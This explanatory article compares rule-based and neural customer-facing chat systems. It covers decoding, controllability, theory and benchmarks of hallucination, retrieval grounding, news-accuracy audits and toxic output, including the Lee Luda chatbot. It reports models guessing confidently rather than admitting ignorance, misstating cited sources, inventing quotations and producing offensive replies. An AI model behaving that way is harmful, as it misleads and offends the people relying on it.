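# Controlling what neural text generators say to the public

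## How rule-based and neural systems produce a reply

A neural text generator is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a learned probability distribution. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Older, rule-based dialogue systems produce replies from hand-written rules and templates (pre-written sentences with gaps that software fills from data). Companies use both kinds of system to answer customers. Staff can read every sentence a template system can send before any customer sees it, but a neural generator composes its sentences on the spot, so nobody has written or approved them.

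The first systems were scripted. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and working their words into stock replies. GUS, a travel-planning system of 1977, introduced the frame, a set of blanks that the system fills by asking questions. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this as the dominant industrial design for over thirty years, and Apple's Siri used it. From about 2015, researchers trained sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that take in one string of words and generate another, on transcripts of human conversation. The transformer, a network design published in 2017, became the general-purpose choice. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) dates prompting to 2019, when people began typing requests in plain words instead of training a new model for each task.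 ChatGPT brought prompted models to the general public in November 2022, and current models also act as agents that call databases and other programs during a conversation.

### The refund question under rules

Suppose a passenger types "Can I get a refund on this ticket?" into an airline's chat window. (The airline, its fares and the numbers in this example are invented.) A rule-based system produces a reply in four steps.

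A rule-based system first classifies the request by identifying the intent, which is what the customer wants done, and the slots, which are the details needed to do it. The simplest method is a hand-written pattern. For an alarm clock, Jurafsky and Martin give `wake me (up) | set (the|an) alarm | get me up`; an airline might use `refund | money back | cancel my (ticket|booking)`. Most systems now use a trained classifier for this step, so a "rule-based" system may well contain machine learning. The classifier can put a question in the wrong category, but it only sorts incoming messages and cannot generate text.

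Next the system updates the dialogue state, its running record of the conversation. It sets the intent to REQUEST_REFUND. "This ticket" doesn't identify a booking by itself, but if the passenger gave a booking reference two messages ago, the record still holds it.

A policy then picks the next action. In early commercial systems, the policy was simply to ask questions until every slot was full, query the database, and report the result. More careful policies also depend on the system's confidence that it has understood. Jurafsky and Martin describe one with three confidence thresholds. Below the lowest, the system says that it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks the customer to confirm. Between the middle and the highest, it confirms in passing while asking the next question, and above the highest it proceeds without confirming.

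Last, the system fills a template. For the airline, the rule and its template might look like this:

```
IF   intent = REQUEST_REFUND
AND  booking is filled
AND  fare_type = FLEX
AND  today <= deadline
THEN send R1

R1:  "Yes. You can get a refund on ticket {booking} until
      {deadline}. The amount is {amount}."
```

For a flexible ticket, the passenger reads: "Yes. You can get a refund on ticket KX48T2 until 14 May. The amount is €182." If the booking slot is empty, a different rule applies and the passenger gets a request for the reference number.

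### The same question to a neural generator

A neural generator has none of these stages. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the software first assembles a context: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), any earlier messages, and the new question. It splits this text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and runs the lists through the network. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again. The loop stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

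The probabilities come from training. The network first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training, which is meant to shape behaviour, then adjusts the network using examples of instructions and good responses, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. The basic loop does not look up whether this passenger's fare allows refunds. The airline can put its refund policy in the system prompt, but the policy is then more text that shifts the probabilities, and no program executes it as software executes the rule above.

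Here is a toy version, with punctuation left out and only a few tokens at each step.

| Step | Reply so far | Probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Yes 0.6, No 0.3, Sorry 0.1 |
| 2 | Yes | fully 0.5, partly 0.4, always 0.1 |
| 3 | Yes, fully | refundable 0.9, exchangeable 0.1 |

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

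P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In a chat, the probability of each word also depends on the context (system prompt, earlier messages and question). Multiplying the word probabilities gives "Yes, fully refundable" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. If "refundable" is just as likely after "Yes, partly", then "Yes, partly refundable" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.216. Two passengers with identical tickets can therefore ask the same question and get different answers, at least one of which is wrong.

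How often this happens depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same reply. Developers rarely use it with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It picks an unlikely token fairly often, because there are many of them and their combined probability is large enough. A slide in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture illustrates pure sampling with "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." Two common remedies exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability.

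Another remedy is temperature. The network's raw output is a score u for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature τ divides the scores first:

P(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows it. For the first step of the toy reply:

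| Temperature | Yes | No | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. This makes answers more reliable only in the sense that they vary less, not that they are more accurate. If this passenger's fare is non-refundable, a temperature near zero produces the wrong "Yes" practically every time. The answer can still change if a passenger words the question differently, because the new wording is a different context with its own probabilities.

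Some neural generators produce the words of a text together instead of one after another from left to right. *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation* (Tang, Guerin and Lin, 2022) covers this method, called non-autoregressive decoding. It was faster, but its output at the time was generally worse, and left-to-right models remain the most common kind.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Engineers call a system end-to-end when one learned model maps input to finished text, with no hand-written stage deciding content or wording. The term applies to two rather different tasks, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how well a system will do on the other.

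In data-to-text research, the network turns structured data into text. It might receive a record such as `refund(booking=KX48T2, eligible=yes, amount=€182, deadline=14 May)` and return one sentence. The E2E dataset and the WebNLG challenge are popular tests of this skill. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) point out in *Natural Language Generation* that neither requires the system to decide what to communicate. The record already determines the content, so errors are easy to define: the sentence omits a value, gets one wrong, or adds something that is not in the record.

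In dialogue research, the input is the whole conversation and the output is the reply. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021), a doctoral thesis on controlling conversational models, describes networks that learn directly from transcripts and replace the entire pipeline. One network writes the database query, receives the result as further input, and then writes the answer. For the refund question, such a network must determine which ticket the passenger means, whether to look it up, and which conditions to mention. A data-to-text model makes none of these choices. A company that connects a large language model directly to its chat window has an end-to-end system in this wider sense.

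A system can combine rules and a neural network in many ways. An airline could keep the first three steps of the pipeline and use a network only to phrase the result. Jurafsky and Martin describe a cautious way to do this, in which the network generates a sentence with placeholders, such as "[name] has decent service", and ordinary software then inserts the restaurant's name. Because the network never handles the name, it cannot garble it.

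Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, observes that a model that goes from data to text in a single step must still make all the decisions about content, order and phrasing that a pipeline makes. These decisions are implicit in the network, so a developer who objects to one has no specific line of code to examine.

### What it means to control a reply

Reiter treats controllability as a single question of whether developers and users can precisely control what the system does. For an organisation that answers the public, this question combines three demands, and a system can meet one but not another.

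- *Truth.* Statements stay within what is true. The system promises a refund only where the fare allows one.
- *Wording.* The organisation can require or forbid particular phrases. The airline's lawyers may insist on "within 14 days" and ban "guaranteed".
- *Local correction.* Staff can fix one behaviour without changing others. If the answer about children's tickets is wrong, they can repair it and leave the answer about baggage exactly as it was.

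Wording and local correction together make up phrase-level control, the ability to require, forbid or change a particular wording without altering other behaviour.

Templates provide phrase-level control because the system can send only templates filled with permitted values. Searching the templates and values for "guaranteed" therefore shows whether the system could ever send that word. Editing R1 changes the refund sentence and leaves every reply that does not use R1 the same. Control is slightly weaker over the rules that choose a template. If the airline adds the bare word "cancel" to its refund pattern, for example, the pattern will also match questions from customers asking whether their flight has been cancelled, and they will receive the approved refund wording. Ordinary software testing can find this mistake because a hand-written rule treats the same input the same way each time.

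A neural generator has no separate rule like R1 for each reply. Its replies about children's tickets and about baggage come from the same parameters, the numbers set during training, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. Retraining to repair one answer can disturb others. Madotto wrote in 2021 that desirable attributes are hard to change "surgically" in a single network, and that adding a new subject meant retraining the whole model, whereas a modular system needed only some new rules and functions. Prompting has since made many changes much easier, because the operator can edit an instruction instead of the network. But the edited instruction is then in the context of every later reply, including those it was not meant for. Reiter says that changing a prompt sometimes produces the modification a user wants but is not always sufficient. Blocking tokens during decoding can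 enforce some wordings outright, but it does not make the replies true.

*ML is Used More if it Does Not Limit Control* (Reiter, 2019) reports that most clients of Arria, a company that sells text-generation software, did not want "black boxes" they could not configure. They welcomed machine learning for choosing between "a" and "an", but would not give up control over content and terminology. Reiter was Arria's chief scientist at the time, and its customers had presumably come to it because they wanted control. The paper also predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence that demand for control existed, but not of how widespread that demand is today.

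Truth is the demand that templates do not meet automatically. R1's reply is false if the fare database is out of date, if the classifier has misclassified the question, or if the airline has changed its policy without anyone updating the rule. Van Miltenburg and Lin write that rule-based text is usually correct but not always fluent, while neural text is usually fluent but not always correct. They also cite earlier work showing that every type of system can produce false statements. The advantage of templates here is that staff can trace an error to the wrong value, match or rule and correct it there.

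The drawback of a rule-based system is that somebody has to foresee and write every case. A single question about a cancelled booking might involve four fare types, three ways of buying (website, travel agent, loyalty points), cancellation by the passenger or the airline, and requests before or after departure. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 situations, even if many can share a template. Reiter says a wide-coverage system may need thousands of rules, which are expensive and slow to write, whereas a neural system can be relatively cheap and quick to build if suitable training data exist, and a prompted model may need none. Reiter also warns that this comparison is crude, because most of the lifetime cost of successful software is maintenance, and nobody has a good understanding of how the two kinds of system compare on that.

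Rule writers must also anticipate how customers phrase their requests. A passenger who writes "My father is in hospital and I can't fly on Thursday" is very probably asking about a refund, but the message contains none of the phrases in the airline's pattern. Unless someone anticipated this wording or a trained classifier recognizes the request, the system replies that it did not understand.

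## Why neural generators state falsehoods

A neural generator handles a message like the one about the father in hospital well, because its training text contains many ways of asking for the same thing. It is more likely to make a mistake in its answer, such as promising a refund that the fare does not allow. How such errors arise depends on where the facts come from. If the airline's database has returned the booking, the correct terms are in the context and the network only has to put them into words. Without those terms in the context, it has to generate them from what its parameters retain from training.

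### Errors when the system supplies the facts

Data-to-text researchers count errors with the slot error rate (SER), the number of added, missing and wrong data values in a text, divided by the number of values it should express:

SER = (added + missing + wrong) / values in the record

The airline's refund record has four values: booking, eligibility, amount (€182) and deadline. The sentence "You can get a refund of €128 on ticket KX48T2" has the wrong amount and no deadline, so its slot error rate is 2/4, or 50%.

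Some of this error comes from the texts that networks learn to imitate. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) examined the E2E dataset, for which crowd workers wrote short descriptions of restaurants from records. They compared the descriptions with the records using a script of hand-written patterns and found a slot error rate of 17.69% in the training portion.

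One of the records has seven values and describes a coffee shop called Cotto. The paper prints four human descriptions of it, and only the first is accurate. The other three get the name, type of venue, customer rating and nearby landmark right, but not everything else:

| Value in the record | Second writer | Third writer | Fourth writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food: English | correct | correct | missing |
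| Price: less than £20 | wrong ("£20") | missing | correct ("cheap") |
| Area: riverside | correct | wrong ("city centre") | missing |
| Slot error rate | 1/7 = 14% | 2/7 = 29% | 2/7 = 29% |

One writer began, "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre." Another wrote, "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop with one-star located near The Portland Arms." Both are understandable, and a network trained on thousands of records paired with descriptions like these learns that a description may omit the price or change the location.

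Dušek and colleagues cleaned the data by changing each record to match its description. In the third writer's record, they removed the price and set the area to "city centre". The description is still false about Cotto, but it now accurately expresses its record, which is what the network has to learn to do. They then trained a sequence-to-sequence system called TGen on both the original and the cleaned data. With its optional reranker, TGen drafts several sentences, uses a classifier to estimate which values each one expresses, and picks the draft with the fewest apparent errors.

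| TGen's slot error rate | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Without reranker | 15.94% | 0.97% |
| With reranker | 4.27% | 0.12% |

Cleaning the data alone cut the error rate from 15.94% to 0.97%, while the reranker alone cut it to 4.27%. Nearly all the errors were omissions. With neither, missing values accounted for 15.77 of the 15.94 percentage points. The researchers also read 100 outputs from the version with the reranker and found 22 missing values, but no added or wrong ones. With the reranker, repairing only the records whose texts left something out lowered the error rate to 0.53%, while repairing only those whose texts added something lowered it only to 3.09%.

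A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the material it was given. An omission is not a hallucination, but it can mislead a customer just as badly. A passenger who reads about a refund but not its deadline may apply too late, and a count of hallucinations would miss this error.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the improvement. On a cleaned test set with more varied records, the version with the reranker went from 4.05% to 0.87%, which is a large gain but still above 0.12%. With the same data, a different network, SC-LSTM, improved only from 31.51% to 29.37% on the original test, so clean examples don't help every design much. The pattern-matching script also made mistakes in cleaning the data, although a hand check of 400 TGen outputs found only two scoring errors.

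These were small networks that did one task. Developers now mostly prompt general models, so they often have no such training set to clean. The finding should still matter to a company that trains a model on its agents' old replies. If the agents habitually left out a condition, the model will learn to leave it out too.

Dušek and colleagues noted that research on other tasks, such as image captioning and sports reports, mostly found invented content rather than omissions. They thought the likely cause was that the networks had memorised which words usually go together and relied on this more than on the input. A network with no input can rely only on these memorised patterns.

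### Why true training text still produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can be expected to generate errors even if every sentence it learned from was true. Their proof uses the fact that anyone with a good generator could judge whether a sentence is true by checking whether the generator gives it a high probability. If the training data provide no basis for telling true sentences of some kind from false ones, a generator that has learned the general distribution of such sentences will produce false ones.

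The proof concerns a base model, meaning a network after its initial training on text and before post-training. It starts from a finite set of plausible strings and uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid strings and E the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of strings in each.
- p(x) is the probability of string x in the distribution that the training text comes from. All of p falls on valid strings.
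- q(x) is the probability that the trained model generates x.
- err is the total probability that q gives to E, in other words how often the model generates an error.

In a hypothetical true-or-false test, a fair coin decides whether the item x is a valid string drawn from p or an error drawn uniformly at random from E. The model's label for x is "valid" if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "Is It Valid"), is the probability that this label is wrong.

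The quantity δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are in aggregate. Let A be the set of strings with q(x) above 1/|E|, and B the set of all other strings. Then δ = |q(A) − p(A)|. The difference on B is the same size because each distribution sums to 1.

The bound follows in three steps.

1. *Errors that the test accepts.* Each error in A comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). The model generates the same string with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The errors in A therefore add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_iiv.
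2. *Valid strings that the test rejects.* These are the valid strings in B, and they come up in the test with probability p(B)/2. Twice their share of err_iiv is thus p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid strings can absorb very little of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.
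3. *Addition.* Together, the errors in A and B give

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The bound can be checked on a single birthday. Suppose the training sample omits a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test labels every date an error. The test is wrong only when the item is the true date, which is half the time, so err_iiv = 1/2. No string is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364 = 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365 = 99.726%.

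The argument then depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they announce a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the strings in A too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its fit to the training text, and training adjusts the model to improve that fit. Kalai and colleagues also cite measurements showing that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

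### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

A birthday is an arbitrary fact because no pattern in other data reveals it. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples, N. If eight of ten examples state Einstein's birthday and the other two each state the birthday of a different obscure person, the singleton rate is 2/10 = 20%, not 2/3, because N counts examples rather than people.

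The singletons indicate how many facts are missing from the training text. They are not the facts the model gets wrong, since it may well have memorised them. Alan Turing devised this estimate. If 20% of the items in a sample appear only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about 20%. A calibrated model answers new questions with "I don't know" only about as often as such questions are answered that way in its training text. Otherwise it outputs a date, which is right one time in 365.

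For N examples, with probability at least 99%, the result is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and the 2 counts the two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. The usual claim that a 20% singleton rate implies an error rate of at least about 20% therefore holds for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly the best possible under these conditions.

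The conditions are fairly strict. The correct answers are random and independent of each other, each fact has one fixed wording, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The training data also contain no errors, but errors would probably lead to more false statements, because networks can reproduce mistakes they have learned.

Refund terms only partly meet these conditions. An airline's fares follow rules, so a network trained on enough of them may infer a term missing from its training data. But it cannot infer from other airlines' policies that this airline's deadline is 14 days instead of 30, much as it cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's.

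Other errors are unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The two kinds of error need different remedies, since reasoning cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

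### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and it already reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models hinders further progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model has probability c of being right, a guess earns c points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, and developers who choose models by their scores will favor the one that guesses.

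Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The authors expect special hallucination tests to have little effect as long as the tests that developers compete on reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns, on average,

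c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether it explains most of the hallucination in deployed models is much less certain. The evidence is a survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment that trains the same model under two grading schemes, and companies can reward a model in training differently from how public benchmarks score it.

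### Limits of the theory

The bound rules out a base model that is calibrated and also makes no errors on facts it cannot learn. Post-training can trade calibration for accuracy, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A question-answer database joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The airline's template system is built on similar lines.

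The theory also treats all errors alike. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, and a misplaced comma in an address counts the same as a wrong drug dose if both make a statement false. The theory does not cover errors that depend on information outside the conversation either. For example, "Flexible tickets are refundable" may be true but still mislead a passenger who wrongly believes their ticket is flexible.

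Other theorists have asked what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. In a model called language generation in the limit, a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the algorithm must produce a new one from that language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that for any countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

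This does not contradict Kalai's bound, because the algorithm is allowed to generate only a tiny part of the language. A model trained to match the whole distribution of its training text cannot do this. Later work found that avoiding invalid strings conflicts with covering the full range of valid ones.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows an algorithm to keep making errors forever and studies its error rate β, the long-run share of steps at which it makes one. For every β above 0 and up to 1, the paper constructs a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with error rate β but no lower, however much data it has or however well it is designed. All these collections are uncountable, however, and "correct" means only that a string belongs to a formal language. The theorems make it plausible that some error rates have a minimum above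 zero, but they can't be used to calculate one for a chatbot.

### Current results on hard questions

For numbers, one has to test actual models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark designed to remove the reward for guessing. It had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, chosen so that only an expert would know the answers. The models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. A separate model graded each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted, which counts as an abstention (a). Three measures follow:

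- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Its denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model's answers are wrong overall.

In November 2025 the best net score on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. By December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, led version 1.1 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The two versions are not on the same scale, but version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is real and very large.

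Claude Fable 5.2's share of wrong answers follows from its two scores. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, and 12/21 is 57%. Rounding in the published scores could move this figure between about 51% and 63%, but not below half. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting, which had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate in 2025, gives the other row of this table:

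| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original version | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Wrong answers have become far less common mainly because the newer model can answer far more questions correctly. It has improved less at abstaining when it cannot. Despite the instruction to abstain, it still gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

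Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When it cannot give the correct answer, it almost always declines or gives a partial one. The rate does not measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates a very small model by current standards, ranks third at 8%.

Which of these results is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point for each, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai's scheme. If it deducted nine points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per hundred questions, lower than the zero it would get by declining them all. The model might decline more often if its instructions stated that penalty. The 12% rate of wrong answers doesn't predict how often an airline's chatbot would be wrong, because these are expert questions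 and the model answered from memory.

### What retrieval from documents repairs

The standard remedy for poor memory is retrieval grounding. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's context, so the model can answer from them. For the refund question, it might find the airline's fare conditions.

Retrieval addresses the birthday problem because the model no longer needs to have seen the fact in training. It also lets staff change the information by editing a document, and lets readers check an answer against its source. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination. They add that the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing conclusive, and that a search does not correct a miscalculation. The model also still needs knowledge from its training. Jackson and colleagues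 observe that a model has to understand an acronym, for example, before it can search efficiently for what the acronym refers to.

A generator that uses retrieval also has to express the facts in its input faithfully, as with the restaurant descriptions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest public test of this with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 replies.

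They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. This figure includes missing context and faulty sourcing, so it is not a rate of false statements. Sourcing problems, such as a cited page that did not support the claim, affected 31% of replies, and significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants, because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of replies.

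The individual errors show several ways in which an answer can go wrong even with a source attached:

- *The document is out of date.* Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006.
- *The answer misstates the document.* Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described tariffs meant to punish both countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
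- *The answer contradicts itself.* Asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and also gave the date of his death in April.
- *A quotation changes.* Of the 1,053 replies that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, including quotations that appeared to be invented.

Accuracy varied widely by subject. Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An airline should face fewer errors from outdated sources, because a fare policy changes less often than a death toll and the airline can restrict the search to documents it maintains. The tariff error could still happen with any document.

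The assistants also almost never declined to answer. The EBU counted 17 refusals across the full set of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported a similar change in its 2025 audit. A year earlier, chatbots had often declined its prompts about false claims in the news, but in 2025 they answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time. Search had given them material for an answer in every case, even when nobody yet knew the facts.

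Even so, among replies that BBC journalists assessed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The two studies used somewhat different methods and product versions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size. The journalists were judging how assistants handled their own employers' work, so they had expert knowledge of the sources but also an interest in the result.

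*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that the EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Newer tests by other organisations used different questions, so their results can't extend the EBU's series, but they suggest improvement on one kind of error. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries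 that appear above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the replies to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many accurate answers, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were subtler. Some replies presented outdated policies or figures as current. Others stated a rule without saying that it applied in only one part of the United Kingdom.

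## Why neural generators produce offensive text

A reply can state every detail of a refund correctly and still insult the passenger. Researchers call offensive text like this toxic. Many measure toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave the discussion.

A neural generator can produce offensive text because of its parameters or its context. It learns its parameters from training text before release, and some systems keep learning from users afterwards. The context contains the user's messages, which the model may continue or agree with, and the operator's instructions, which can change the model's whole persona.

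### Offensive material in the training text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), from the time of GPT-3, is the best-known test of what models learn from web text. It took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. About 77,000 of the first halves were harmless, meaning that Perspective rated them less than 50% likely to be toxic. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every first half. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

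| Model | After a harmless opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-2, trained further on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, trained further on toxic text | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-2 with a list of banned words | 43% | 81% |

GPT-3's 50% is the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, not the share of all continuations that were toxic. If every opening carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per continuation would be enough, because 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ is about 0.50. Some openings are riskier than others, so the true average must have been higher than 2.7%. Such a rate is high for a public service. *GLaM* (2021), which ran a similar test on a later model, considers even one toxic suggestion in a hundred likely to be a serious problem for an application.

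Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 documents had also appeared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which it had banned. Further training of GPT-2 gives better evidence that training text causes toxic output, because Gehman and colleagues started from the same network each time and changed only the text. Non-toxic text roughly halved the figure for harmless openings, and toxic text raised it to 77%. The exact percentages depend on Perspective, whose ratings matched the researchers' own judgement on about 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

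Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, is a clear public case of source material reaching users. Its developer, Scatter Lab, trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of the messaging app KakaoTalk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Luda answered by selecting one of them. The first Luda was therefore not strictly a neural text generator. People had written its sentences to friends and partners, and nobody had approved them for the public.

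Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and attracted more than 750,000 users. The company suspended it 20 days later, on 12 January 2021, after complaints about racist, homophobic and ableist replies. That month, Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported that the company had decided to discard the database and the model. Replacing Luda took much longer than 20 days. Scatter Lab trained a successor on new data without gender or age information, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*, and added a model to detect abusive messages from users.

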